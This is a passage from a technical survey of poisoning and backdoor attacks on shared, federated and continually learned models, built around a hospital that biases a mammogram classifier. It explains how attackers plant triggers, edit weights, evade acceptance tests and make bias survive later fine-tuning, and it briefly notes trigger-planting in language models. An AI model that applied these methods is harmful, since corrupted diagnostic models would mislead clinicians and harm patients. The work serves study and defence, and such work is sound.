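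A malicious partner can limit forgetting in the same ways as an honest one. Rehearsal works because the old examples produce a gradient that opposes any training step that would harm performance on them. If the owner has sent no old examples, mammograms from a public collection may work instead, provided they rely on the same parts of the network.

The shared model's own predictions can replace the missing labels, and to some extent the missing images. Outside the target set, the partner wants the returned model to agree with the shared one, and it can run the shared model on any image it likes. Write q_k for the probability that the shared model gives to class k. In the gradient formula for the last layer, q_k takes the place of the label:

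∇L = (p_k − q_k) h

When fine-tuning starts, p_k equals q_k and there is no pull. If training on other examples moves the prediction for this image, the gradient pulls it back. Unlike training on a radiologist's label, the method also preserves the shared model's mistakes, which helps an attacker who wants to imitate that model. The method protects only the behaviour that the partner's images bring out. If the first hospital's scanner produces a kind of shadow that never occurs in the second hospital's images, the classifier's response to that shadow can change without the partner knowing.

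### When the attacker has the model and none of its data

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who downloads a published network, has none of its training or test data, and republishes a version with a hidden trigger. They therefore used the network itself to generate substitute training data. For a face-recognition network, they averaged unrelated public photographs, then adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the image to one person with high confidence, and repeated this for every person it was trained to recognize. Most of the resulting images did not resemble those people, but they reported that training on them gives about the same accuracy as training on the original images.

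They derived the trigger from the network too. They found that an arbitrary logo has a weak effect spread over most of the neurons, so the network can learn to respond to it only if many weights grow, which harms its normal behaviour. They therefore chose only the trigger's shape and position, and computed pixel values that strongly activate a few neurons in a hidden layer. They then retrained the layers after those neurons on a dataset that contained each substitute image twice, once with its own class and once with the trigger and the target label. If the network already responds strongly to the trigger, the second term of the objective can fall with a smaller change to the weights, which leaves less damage to normal behaviour to correct through the first term.

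They applied the attack to networks for recognising faces and speech, estimating age, judging the attitude of a sentence and steering a car. Inputs with the trigger received the target label 96.58% of the time when they came from the original data and 97.15% of the time when they came from other sources. On the original data without the trigger, the networks' error rate rose by 2.35 percentage points on average. On the first hospital's 5,000 test images, a loss of that size would be about seven standard errors, so substitute data did not entirely prevent forgetting. A partner with real images of the same kind could probably do better.

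Liu and colleagues rejected plain incremental learning because it tends to change the weights only slightly, to retain the model's abilities, and such small changes can't override what the model already does. For example, the model would probably still identify a triggered photograph of somebody in the original training set as that person. This is the conflict between the second and third terms again, since limiting forgetting also limits the attack. However, Souly and colleagues planted triggers in language models with ordinary fine-tuning, so the difficulty probably depends on how tightly the fine-tuning limits changes to the weights and what data the attacker has.

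### Changing the weights directly

An attacker can also adjust the weights without using the training set, until a few chosen inputs get the wrong label. Liao and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University studied this for an attacker with access to the server where a customer's model is trained and stored. They used only the second and third terms of the objective, the loss on the chosen inputs and the distance from the original weights. In their image network, which read handwritten digits, they changed only the last two layers. They stopped as soon as every chosen input received its target label.

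Changing the label of one digit lowered the network's overall accuracy by 0.35 percentage points on average, and changing two lowered it by 0.39. On 10,000 test images, 0.35 points is about 35 extra errors for the one the attacker wanted. The loss depended heavily on the images. Relabelling five pictures of an 8 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while relabelling five pictures of a 7 lowered it by 10.3. A much simpler spam filter, with only one layer of weights, lost 0.68 points when one email was relabelled and nearly 45 when five were. Such losses are to be expected without the first term, because a model can stay close to the old weights and still give different answers. Liao and colleagues suspect that the image network lost less accuracy because such networks tend to overfit, but did not test this.

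In the same study, relabelling one to five training examples and then training from scratch never worked for the image network and worked in at most 5% of attempts for the spam filter. An attempt counted only if all the relabelled examples ended up with their false labels. The comparison overstates the advantage of direct changes, because the direct method ran until it succeeded, while the relabelled examples had to compete with thousands of correct ones. A dishonest partner could leave those correct examples out.

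Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, found a way for an attacker to preserve the classification of ordinary inputs without having any of those inputs. The attacker publishes the part of a network that turns images into features. Someone else adds a classifier and fine-tunes the whole network on data the attacker never sees. The attacker has one image that the finished system should misclassify and one image from the desired class. The researchers call the first image a trigger, although it is unaltered.

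The method first makes many noisy copies of each image and finds the features that are large and almost constant across the copies, on the assumption that the classifier relies on these. For every weight in a chosen layer, it then estimates how far a change would move the target image's features towards those of the other image, and how much the change would disturb the other image's own features. The second estimate is a rough substitute for the harm to all the inputs that the attacker cannot test. The method changes only the weights that score well on both estimates, and repeats the process until the target's features stop moving.

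One test attacked a skin-cancer classifier built from a network trained on everyday photographs and 3,239 images of skin lesions. The classifier's overall accuracy was 77.2%. The attack tried to have particular patients' lesions misdiagnosed, for instance a malignant one as an epidermal one. With the best settings, it succeeded for 98% of the target images, even after the system's developer had fine-tuned the altered network. Accuracy on lesions fell by 0.3 points, or about two of the roughly 650 test images. Changing more weights lowered the success rate to 80% and increased the accuracy loss to 1.2 points, while changing very few lowered the success rate to 76%. The attack could also make the classifier misdiagnose ten images at once in 90% of attempts, but accuracy then fell by 1.2 points.

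Ji and colleagues attribute the small losses to the size of modern networks, whose millions of weights make it possible to change the response to one input without affecting the rest. The attack did work on slightly altered copies of the target images, but those copies showed the same lesions. These results don't show that direct changes to the weights could make a classifier miss a whole type of tumour in patients the attacker has never seen.

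Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Poisoning Attack on Neural Network Without Reference Data*, removed the need for an image from the desired class, so their attacker needs only the model and the target input. They state the goal as the first two terms of the objective. They have no ordinary data to compute the first term, so they estimate from the model which weights they can change without much harm. The second hospital could skip this estimate because it has correctly labeled mammograms. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 96% on ImageNet, but only 81% on a collection of skin lesions. Changing a ResNet-50 network took about four minutes on their server. More recent work on direct weight changes includes *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026).

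### The same attack in federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious client has to overcome the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement, in which the client exaggerates its changes so that the average comes out as the model it wants. Suppose ten clients count equally and the malicious one wants to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.56. If the other nine leave it at 0.50, the malicious client reports 1.10, and the average is (9 × 0.50 + 1.10)/10 = 0.56. The method works best late in training, when honest changes largely cancel out.

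They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 100 clients, ten of which the server chose at random in each round. They wanted the model to label cars of a certain kind, such as green ones, as birds. These attacks target a subpopulation and need no added trigger, although the researchers call them backdoors. After a malicious client took part in a single round, the merged model mislabelled almost all the targeted cars, and its accuracy on other pictures did not change. The effect then faded gradually. However, they measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures, which is weak evidence that the attack works on green cars in general.

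Poisoning data was far less effective than model replacement. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well with model replacement as one with 20% did with poisoned data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, where the attacker wanted the model to complete certain sentences with a chosen word, 8 malicious clients were enough for a 50% success rate with model replacement, compared with 400 with poisoned data. When Bhagoji and colleagues put 1,000 mislabelled copies of the target picture into one client's training set, the copies had no effect on the merged model.

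Most of this gap comes from the averaging, which a share-and-return partner does not face. The malicious client's 1,000 copies failed because its update counted for only a tenth of the total. The 50-fold difference in the number of clients is therefore a poor guide to how much a partner would gain from model poisoning. The partner mainly gains control over the attack's side effects.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still treats these as the main options. It describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical federated systems, because the method assumes a stronger attacker. It also warns that the model may forget a lone client's backdoor over later rounds. A share-and-return partner replaces the model whenever the owner accepts its version.

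DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, a summary of research by IBM, Princeton and others, describes the same danger for military coalitions whose members share model parameters instead of their sensitive data. A member with its own interests would have a clearer motive to poison the model than a hospital would.

### Poisoning the data or the model

The two routes suit different attackers, as the table shows.

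| | Poisoning the data | Poisoning the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Some influence over the training examples; the attacker may never see the model | The model's weights and the power to return altered ones; in some attacks, no data beyond the target input |
| Precision | Depends on how the training responds to the examples; an outsider cannot correct the result | The attacker can balance success against side effects and check both before returning the model |
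| Traces in the weights | Changes that ordinary training produced, though from false examples | Sometimes changes confined to a few layers or weights, or an unusual distribution of changes |

A dishonest partner can use both routes at once, and would probably want to. Direct changes to the weights have worked best on single images, while targeting a subpopulation, such as smooth-edged malignant masses, calls for training on examples of it. The partner could flip the labels on those examples and use the first and third terms to protect everything else.

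The traces do not reliably distinguish an attacker from an honest partner. Liao and colleagues changed only the last two layers of their image network, which an owner with the shared model could see at once. But an honest partner who retrains only the last layers leaves the same pattern. In the experiment of Bhagoji and colleagues, the attack with only the target term produced an update with far more near-zero changes and a narrower range than an honest client's. When they added the other two terms, the distribution of changes looked much like an honest one.

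Poisoning the data leaves more evidence outside the weights than poisoning the model. Flipped labels remain in the partner's files unless someone removes them, and an auditor with access could compare them with the original diagnoses. A partner who poisons the model can hand over a clean dataset. An auditor who retrained on that dataset would get a somewhat different model from the one the partner returned, but Ji and colleagues point out that two honest training runs on the same data also produce different models.

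## How do incremental learning pipelines expose the model?

A dishonest partner can carry out any of the attacks described so far in a single round of sharing. Incremental learning repeats the exchange, often with several partners, and each partner inherits the changes earlier ones made to the model. How much damage one partner can do depends heavily on how the pipeline combines the partners' changes.

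### The model's path through several rounds

Suppose one hospital sends its mammogram classifier to a second hospital and adopts the version it gets back. It sends this version to a third hospital, adopts the result, and then sends that to the second hospital for another round.

The hand-off gives the second hospital a complete copy of the weights, which it can keep. When the classifier comes back, it can subtract the weights it returned from the ones it now receives and study what the third hospital's training changed.

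The owner does not see the images or labels during fine-tuning. Each new partner has its own scanners, patients and labelling habits, so the owner can learn little from one partner's honest round about how much the next partner's training should change the model.

Receiving the fine-tuned model back exposes the owner because a single file contains all the changes. A useful adaptation to the second hospital's scanner and a failure to detect smooth-edged cancers are in the same weights, and the owner has no simple way to adopt one without the other. It could move its own weights only part of the way towards the returned ones, but that would weaken the improvement as well as the flaw.

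Once the owner adopts a returned model, it becomes the baseline for judging the next one. In the running example, the shared model recognised 47 of the 50 smooth-edged malignant masses among the first hospital's 5,000 test images. Suppose the second hospital takes part in four rounds and makes the classifier miss about 12 more of these masses each time. Each round lowers overall accuracy by about 0.24 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.34 points. After the fourth round, the classifier misses all 50 masses. An owner who compares each returned model only with the previous one sees four small drops, while a comparison with the original model would show the whole loss.

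The third hospital receives the biased classifier without any earlier version, so it cannot tell which behaviour came from the first hospital's images and which from the second hospital's attack. If it limits forgetting by keeping the model's outputs close to those of the version it received, it may preserve the bias too. The bias also becomes harder to trace with each round, because one more participant could have introduced it. An owner who keeps a copy of every returned model can at least test the copies in sequence and find the round in which the errors began.

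After a few rounds of fine-tuning, the owner's test set no longer covers everything the model has learned. The first hospital still tests on its own mammograms, but the classifier has also learned from the third hospital's images, which the first hospital has never seen. A later partner could damage what it learned from those images without lowering any score the owner measures.

### Four ways to organise the training

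The simplest design is a loop between an owner and one partner. In a longer chain, institutions pass the model directly to one another. *A Peer-to-peer Federated Continual Learning Network for Improving CT Imaging* (2023) describes several institutions training a shared model once each, in a set order. Its cyclic version repeats the sequence and limits forgetting partly through the number of rounds each institution trains.

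*Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (2017) tested such a cycle, which it calls cyclical weight transfer, on images of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The experiment split 6,000 patients among 20 simulated institutions, each with too few to train a network better than guessing on its own. The network moved to the next institution after one pass through the local images. The experiment included no attacker, but in this design only the next institution is in a position to test the network, unless a coordinator does so at every step. Even if that institution tested an 80% accurate network on all 300 of its patients, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 2.3 percentage points.

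In class-incremental learning on a data stream, the model's owner usually does the training, and other parties supply the data for new classes without handling the weights. This design is vulnerable because training is split into steps, called tasks, and one supplier may provide all the data for a task. In federated averaging, by contrast, clients train the model, but each determines only part of the result.

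| Pipeline | Who trains the model | Weight of one malicious contribution | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner in a loop | The partner | 1 if the owner adopts the returned model | The owner, on its own test set |
| Institution to institution, once or in cycles | Each institution in turn | 1 at the hand-off, before later institutions train | The next institution, or a coordinator if there is one |
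| Class-incremental learning on a data stream | The owner | Up to all the data for one task, but no control of the weights | The owner, who also sees the data |
| Federated averaging | Many clients at once | The client's share of the average, such as 0.1 | The server, which can compare the clients |

### Averaged and unaveraged updates

Write θ for the weights that the server sends out, Δ_i for the change that client i makes to them, and a_i for that client's share in the average. The new weights are:

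θ_new = θ + a_1 Δ_1 + a_2 Δ_2 + … + a_n Δ_n

With ten clients that count equally, every a_i is 0.1, so a malicious update enters at a tenth of its size. In a serial hand-off, there is only one update, and it enters in full:

θ_new = θ + Δ

The toy classifier from the previous section recognises cancer by a density weight of 3. The attacker changes its smooth-outline weight from 0 to −3, which lowers the predicted probability of cancer for a smooth malignant mass from 95% to 5%. If the owner adopts this model, the attack is complete. If a server instead averages it with nine models that leave the smooth-outline weight at 0, the new weight is −0.3 and the predicted probability is still 92%.

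Averaging also makes it more useful for the attacker to repeat the attack. Suppose the malicious client sets its own copy of the smooth-outline weight to −3 in every round, and the honest clients leave that weight unchanged. After t rounds, the averaged weight is −3 × (1 − 0.9^t). In the seventh round it passes −1.5, where the model starts to classify the mass as benign. Honest clients whose own data include smooth-edged cancers would push the weight back, so the attack could take much longer or never succeed. A deep network's outputs also do not change in proportion to its weights, so these figures are only a rough guide.

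Adding participants makes a compromise more likely in both designs, but it dilutes a compromised participant's influence only in federated averaging. Suppose that each of 20 institutions independently has a 2% chance of being dishonest or of having an intruder. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, whether they average their models or pass one along. With equal shares, a single compromised institution controls a twentieth of each update in federated averaging, but in the serial design it controls the whole model on every visit. The institution that trains last in the final cycle has a further advantage, because nobody trains after it.

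### Label flipping among fifty clients

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured how the number of malicious clients and the timing of their attacks affect an averaged model. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, and did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained the current model on their own images, and the server averaged the five results. The malicious clients could change only the labels on their images. In one attack, they labelled all their dog images as cats.

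| Share of clients that are malicious | Loss of accuracy on dogs (points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

With 40% of the clients malicious, the network recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. With 10% malicious, three attacks on CIFAR-10 each lowered accuracy on the relabelled class by about 6 points, while accuracy on the eight classes not involved in the relabelling changed by at most 0.34 points in total. This targeted attack needs no knowledge of the model, so partners with no technical skill can carry it out.

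Tolpegin and colleagues then restricted the attack to certain rounds. When the malicious clients took part only before round 75, accuracy on the relabelled class dropped, then recovered soon after they stopped. The final models were about as good as unattacked models, although a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach that level. When the malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards, accuracy on the class swung sharply from round to round, depending on how many of them the server had chosen.

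The last round mattered most. If it included at least one malicious client, the final accuracy on the relabelled class was on average 12.1 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24.5 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, than if all five clients were honest. In the worst case, where the attackers labelled coats as shirts, the final model recognised 51.5% of coats instead of 89.6%. If the server draws five of 50 clients at random and five of the 50 are malicious, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client. An attacker can raise this share by being available more often than honest clients, for instance by keeping phones plugged in and connected during the day. With at least 10% of the clients malicious, this raised the accuracy loss on the relabelled class above 20 points.

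A partner in the share-and-return loop gets the favourable timing without any such effort. The owner sends out a model that has finished its main training, and if the owner uses the returned version immediately, the partner's round is the last one. The comparison is limited because the 50 clients had random samples of the same images, whereas two hospitals have different patients and scanners.

### Does the objection from production systems apply?

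*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, argues that research on federated learning assumes more malicious clients than an attacker could control in a production service that real users depend on. Ten percent of the clients is five in an experiment with 50, but 8,000 in a word-prediction service with 80,000 phones, the size that Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated. The attacker would have to buy or infect all 8,000 phones, or bribe their owners. The label-flipping results support the objection, since the attack on dogs achieved nothing with 2% of the clients. The objection is weaker for attackers who alter the model itself, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only eight of their 80,000 clients to succeed half the time.

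The objection does not apply to serial sharing. An attacker needs a large share of malicious clients only when averaging with honest clients dilutes the attack. In a serial hand-off, the attacker needs to corrupt only one organisation, or one training server inside it. Even if ten hospitals did average their models, one dishonest hospital would already be the 10% that seems implausible among phones. It is still doubtful that a hospital would have any reason to cheat, but an intruder could poison the model from inside an honest one.

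### General damage through a stream of tasks

Research on poisoning continual learners mostly concerns people who supply data to an owner who trains the model. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) compared six earlier attacks of this kind. Four required the attacker to see the model during training, and four required access to the data of several tasks. Pawlak and colleagues consider these requirements unrealistic for a data supplier. A share-and-return partner, however, routinely receives the model, and one that takes part repeatedly controls several tasks.

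Their own attacker is much weaker. It supplies the data for one task, never sees the model, and knows nothing about earlier or later tasks. It leaves the labels correct and degrades the images with an ordinary effect such as blurring. It aims to damage the model generally, without choosing a particular wrong answer.

In the main experiments, each task introduced new classes, and the training method kept no old examples. One attack blurred every image in the task. Another, called "bait", blurred only the images of half the classes, so that the network could separate the classes by sharpness and learn less about what the objects looked like. The experimenters split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two new classes each and applied the bait attack to the third. They trained one network on all the classes together and two others task by task, one with a penalty for changing the old model's outputs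 and the other with 2,000 stored examples from earlier tasks. The table shows each network's final accuracy.

| Training | Classes before the poisoned task | Classes after it | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 93.1% → 83.8% |
| Task by task, with a penalty and no stored examples | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% | 60.5% → 46.0% |
| Task by task, with 2,000 stored examples | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% | 79.1% → 71.3% |

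When the network learned all the classes together, the blurred images harmed only the poisoned task. When it learned them in sequence without stored examples, the same images also lowered its performance by 18.5 points on earlier classes and 13.7 on later ones, because it had no clean examples from other classes to counteract the poisoned task during training. Stored examples eliminated the damage to other classes. Pawlak and colleagues caution that their set-up guarantees clean stored examples, which an owner could not count on in practice. Attackers can also target the stored examples, and *Amnesia* (2026) presents a newer "replay attack" on continual learners.

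Making the penalty against forgetting ten times stronger did not solve the problem either. It reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1. When the penalty applied to changes in the weights instead of the outputs, the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 18.2% to 14.8%, but this result is not very informative because accuracy was so low even without the attack.

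The attacker has to damage nearly all the images in the classes it targets. Blurring 80% of the images in half the classes did far less harm than blurring all of them. This would seriously limit someone who contributes a small part of a large dataset, but it is a minor limitation in incremental learning, where a single supplier may provide all the data for a task. Pawlak and colleagues add that the trainer's usual check fails because the validation images come from the same poisoned supply, and the network scores reasonably well on them.

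An owner in the share-and-return loop is better protected here because it has its own test images. In the experiment, testing the model on earlier classes would have revealed the 18.5-point loss at once. But such a loss would not prove an attack. A hospital with a faulty scanner could return much the same model in good faith after training it on blurred, correctly labeled images.

Rehearsal with a second network that generates old examples creates a different weakness. In an attack by Kang and colleagues, described by Pawlak and colleagues, the attacker adds a pattern to the training images, which changes how the classifier labels them. The generator cannot reproduce the pattern, so the classifier later rehearses on images that lack it and have the wrong labels. The attack therefore takes effect in a later round than the poisoned one, and increases forgetting.

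### Damage that waits for a later update

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on services that keep training on incoming data but stop if a monitor detects a drop in accuracy. Accuracy stays normal for a long period, and then the damage appears in a single step. Here too, the attacker aims for general damage.

It exploits the way one training step affects images outside the batch. Write V for a set of validation images, S for the next batch and β for the learning rate. A step on S changes the loss on V by approximately:

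−β ∇L(V) · ∇L(S)

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker uses the earlier steps to move the weights to a point where the product is negative for one particular batch, the trigger batch. This is a batch of training data, unlike a backdoor trigger, which appears in the inputs of the finished model. Training on the trigger batch then makes the model worse on everything, even if the batch's images and labels are normal. A second condition keeps each preparatory update close to what clean data would have produced, so accuracy stays within its usual range.

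The experiments began with a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes through the data. In a simulation of online learning, where the attacker could only make small changes to the images, preparation followed by a poisoned trigger batch lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 70.1% in one step. A poisoned batch of the same strength without preparation lowered it by 2.9 points. Accuracy fell much further in a simulation of federated learning, where the attacker altered the updates directly. After 1,000 preparatory steps, accuracy was still 82.09%, but one step on an unaltered batch then reduced it to 27.66%. With the same limit on the size of the updates, a poisoned batch without preparation lowered accuracy only to 72.07%.

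A partner who runs the training has the kind of control that produced the larger drop, and could return a model that passes the acceptance test but collapses when somebody trains it further. But the attacker in these experiments knew the trigger batch and used it to prepare the weights, whereas the second hospital does not know which mammograms the third will train on, or in what order. The damage also would not last, because a fall to 28% is obvious and the owner can go back to the previous version. The attack is more dangerous to a service that updates itself continuously than to hospitals that exchange a model a few times a year. For those hospitals, the main lesson is that a model's accuracy when tested may not predict how it responds to further training.

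In federated continual learning, clients learn successive tasks and a server averages their models, which lets an attacker exploit the order of the tasks. Trinh (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models*, designed two such attacks. In the first, a client claims to train on the current task but trains on another. The second reverses the usual penalty against forgetting, so moving the weights away from their old values lowers the client's loss. The client still learns the current task, which should make its update look more like an honest one. Both attacks aim to cause general forgetting, so an owner who still has test images from the old tasks would probably notice the result.

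### Making the model forget one earlier task

The attacker in Li and Ditzler's *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* has a narrower aim. They want the model to forget one earlier task and keep the others, but don't care which wrong answers the model gives on that task. In the terms used earlier, the attack targets a group of inputs and is error-generic.

The attacker knows the model's weights and has data from both the old task and the new one. Adding old images with false labels to the new training data would be easiest, but somebody might spot them. Li and Ditzler instead applied the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues to a whole task, altering correctly labelled new images to affect training as mislabelled old ones would. The attacker changes each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range. It recomputes the changes after every task,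 so it needs the current weights each time.

In one test, a small network was trained on three tasks in turn: handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and Japanese characters. The attacker poisoned the second and third tasks to make the network forget the digits. With 15% of the training images poisoned, accuracy on digits fell by 11 to 14 points for three continual-learning methods, for example from 66.7% to 53.3%. Accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less than 2 points. When the attacker instead added mislabelled digits amounting to 10% of the data, accuracy on digits fell to between 2.6% and 4.8%.

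The second test is closer to the hospitals' situation because the question stayed the same and only the images changed. The network learned to read digits at five rotations, one after another. With 15% poisoning, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points on the first rotation and by 2 to 5 points on the second. It is harder to make a network forget one kind of image when another kind looks similar.

The owner's test set would probably expose this attack if the model forgot the owner's own task. A loss of 13 points on the first hospital's mammograms would end the exchange. An attack on what another partner taught the model is more worrying. If the second hospital made the classifier forget how to classify images from the third hospital's scanner, the first hospital would see no loss unless it had obtained test images from the third. The third hospital might notice when it next received the model.

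### A backdoor that waits for a new class

*Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, describes an attack that takes effect only after another developer extends the model. The attacker publishes a trained image classifier with a backdoor that does not affect its predictions. When another developer downloads the classifier and adds new classes, it begins to assign any image with the trigger to one of them. The errors are targeted, in that they occur only on inputs with the trigger, but the attacker does not know in advance what the new classes will be.

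The method uses a trigger that lowers each of a classifier's scores z_k by the same number d. This doesn't change the probabilities, since each e^(z_k) shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a mass gets a score of 2 for "benign" and 5 for "malignant", which makes it 95% likely to be malignant. If d is 20, the trigger lowers the scores to −18 and −15, and the probability is still 95%. Now the developer adds a class for a rare type of lesion, and the model gives this mass a score of −2 for it. The new class has a probability below 0.1% without the trigger, but with it, −2 is by far the highest score, and the model is almost certain that the mass is the rare lesion.

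Jiang and colleagues built this attack in two ways. The first fine-tunes the whole network to lower the scores of existing classes when the trigger is present. The second trains a single neuron in the layer before the output to respond strongly to the trigger, and gives it the same large negative weight for every existing class. A new class gets fresh weights, so the neuron does not lower its score.

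The CIFAR-10 experiment started with a network trained on nine classes and then added the tenth. The trigger was a 6 × 6 pixel square in the corner. After the extension, the single-neuron version misclassified 99.95% of images with the trigger when the developer retrained on all the old and new data, and 100% when the developer used a common incremental method with 2,000 stored examples. The fine-tuned version misclassified 80% and 99%, respectively. A random pattern in the same place caused errors in only 2% to 7% of images. Extending the poisoned network produced about the same accuracy on ordinary images as extending a clean one, 90.10% against 90.17% with full retraining.

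A partner could return such a model to the owner instead of publishing it. The acceptance test would be unlikely to catch the attack, because the wrong label doesn't exist yet when the owner runs it. The two hospitals in the running example never change their list of classes, though, so the attack better suits a classifier that keeps gaining classes and accepts pictures from outside, such as a face-recognition system that adds new employees.

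### Attackers who return round after round

Two studies from 2026 include the number of learning rounds in their threat models. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) examines poisoned data aimed at future rounds of learning and names untrusted internet repositories as a likely source. Its attacker is an outsider, in the sense used earlier, who has to wait for the owner to collect the data.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how many tasks they poison, K, out of a total of T. An attack is infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however long the learning continues, and frequent if K grows in proportion to T. The paper also classifies attacks by the size of each poisoning, M, which may or may not grow with time, and by whether the poison shifts the data in a consistent direction. It proves that learning with a defence that checks tasks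 against each other still converges if K grows more slowly than T, under certain assumptions about the noise in the data.

The distinction matters for a fixed group of partners who take turns. If ten hospitals train a model in rotation and one is dishonest in every cycle, K is T/10, so the attack is frequent and the guarantee does not cover it, even though nine of every ten rounds are honest. If the owner drops the dishonest hospital after its third dishonest round, K stays at 3 and the guarantee can apply.

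## Does later fine-tuning remove the bias?

Suppose the first hospital adopts the biased classifier without noticing anything wrong. It then trains the classifier further on its own mammograms, or sends it to a third hospital that trains honestly, and nobody adds more false labels. Whether the classifier keeps missing smooth-edged cancers depends largely on what the new images contain, because training corrects only the errors the classifier makes on them.

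### What clean examples can and cannot correct

Forgetting, which is a problem for an honest partner, helps the owner here because no one keeps training the model on the false labels. But in the last layer, an image that lacks a feature produces no gradient for the weights on that feature. Even a large number of clean examples may therefore leave the bias unchanged if they look nothing like the target set.

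The toy classifier shows both effects. After the attack on its smooth-outline weight, it gives a smooth malignant mass a 5% probability of being malignant. Five gradient steps on one such mass with the correct label, at a learning rate of 0.1, raise this to 66%, and ten steps raise it to 86%. The repair is fast because the model's large initial error produces large gradients. Training on ragged masses, whose smooth-outline value is 0, leaves the smooth-outline weight unchanged.

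The same holds for the classifier with a hidden trigger, which has a weight of 3 for density and −6 for a small mark. A hundred fine-tuning steps on a clean malignant mass raise the density weight to about 3.7, but the predicted probability of cancer for the same mass with the mark rises only from 5% to 9%.

Deep networks are more complicated because the layers that detect the mark also process ordinary images, so clean training can disturb the trigger without targeting it. The table lists predictions derived from the formula. Experiments have tested only some of them.

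| Planted bias | Later clean data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped subpopulation | Include correctly labelled members of the group | Fades quickly |
| Flipped subpopulation | Include no members and nothing similar | Lasts, apart from general forgetting |
| Artificial trigger | Never contain the trigger | Lasts unless training changes the weights a lot |
| Trigger that occurs naturally | Contain it on correctly labelled examples | Fades, at a speed that depends on how often it occurs |

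In the running example, smooth-edged malignant masses make up 1% of the first hospital's test images. If the share is the same among its 20,000 training images, the hospital has about 200 of them, which should be plenty to undo the attack. However, the fine-tuning could also make the model lose some of what it learned from the second hospital's scanner. An attacker who picks a type of tumour that later trainers rarely see avoids the repair altogether.

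### Flipped labels

The best evidence that the effect of flipped labels fades comes from the federated experiment of Tolpegin and colleagues, where accuracy on the relabelled class recovered soon after the malicious clients stopped taking part. The honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of that class, so the experiment matches the first row of the table.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested whether someone who knows which labels are false can repair the model. An attacker flipped labels between classes, and the researchers then corrected them and updated the model. With 2,500 poisoned labels, fine-tuning brought accuracy close to its original level in about 10 seconds, whereas retraining took over 15 minutes. No method removed the effect completely. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out data, which could hide errors in a small group.

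The second row is harder to support. The attack of Jagielski and colleagues relies on a target group that the network can separate from the other data, so later training on the rest should not affect the group much. But their experiments did not include a round of clean fine-tuning. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) makes the right comparison, with a benchmark that tests swapped labels and a trigger side by side. However, it gives the unlearning methods some of the manipulated examples, which an owner would not have because they are in the partner's data.

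### Cleaning image classifiers

Researchers have tested fine-tuning much more often as a defense against triggers, and their results seem to conflict. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that it usually works when the model moves to a new task. They poisoned a network on 100 classes of small images, replaced its last layer and fine-tuned every layer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The success rate of a simple patch trigger fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one pass through the data and to 22.1% after 100. The BadNets traffic-sign trigger also weakened on a new task, though there the user retrained only the last layers.

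The result was different when the task stayed the same, as it does for the two hospitals. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned CIFAR-10 network on the clean version of its own training data. After 100 passes over that data, a trigger that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture still succeeded 97.8% of the time.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, repeated the test with seven triggers and less data. They fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 networks on 2,500 clean images, or 5% of the training set. The average attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 38.9%, but few triggers had rates close to that average after fine-tuning.

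| Trigger | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | 95.0% | 1.5% | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Generated separately for each image | 98.3% | 1.7% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Wave pattern, labels left correct | 98.3% | 2.4% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Slight warping of the image | 89.7% | 17.1% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Hidden pattern specific to each image | 97.9% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
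| Low-frequency pattern | 99.3% | 78.4% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 99.9% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 92.8% |

The owner cannot tell from accuracy on clean pictures which row their network is in. The network with the most persistent trigger ended up more accurate than the one that lost its patch trigger.

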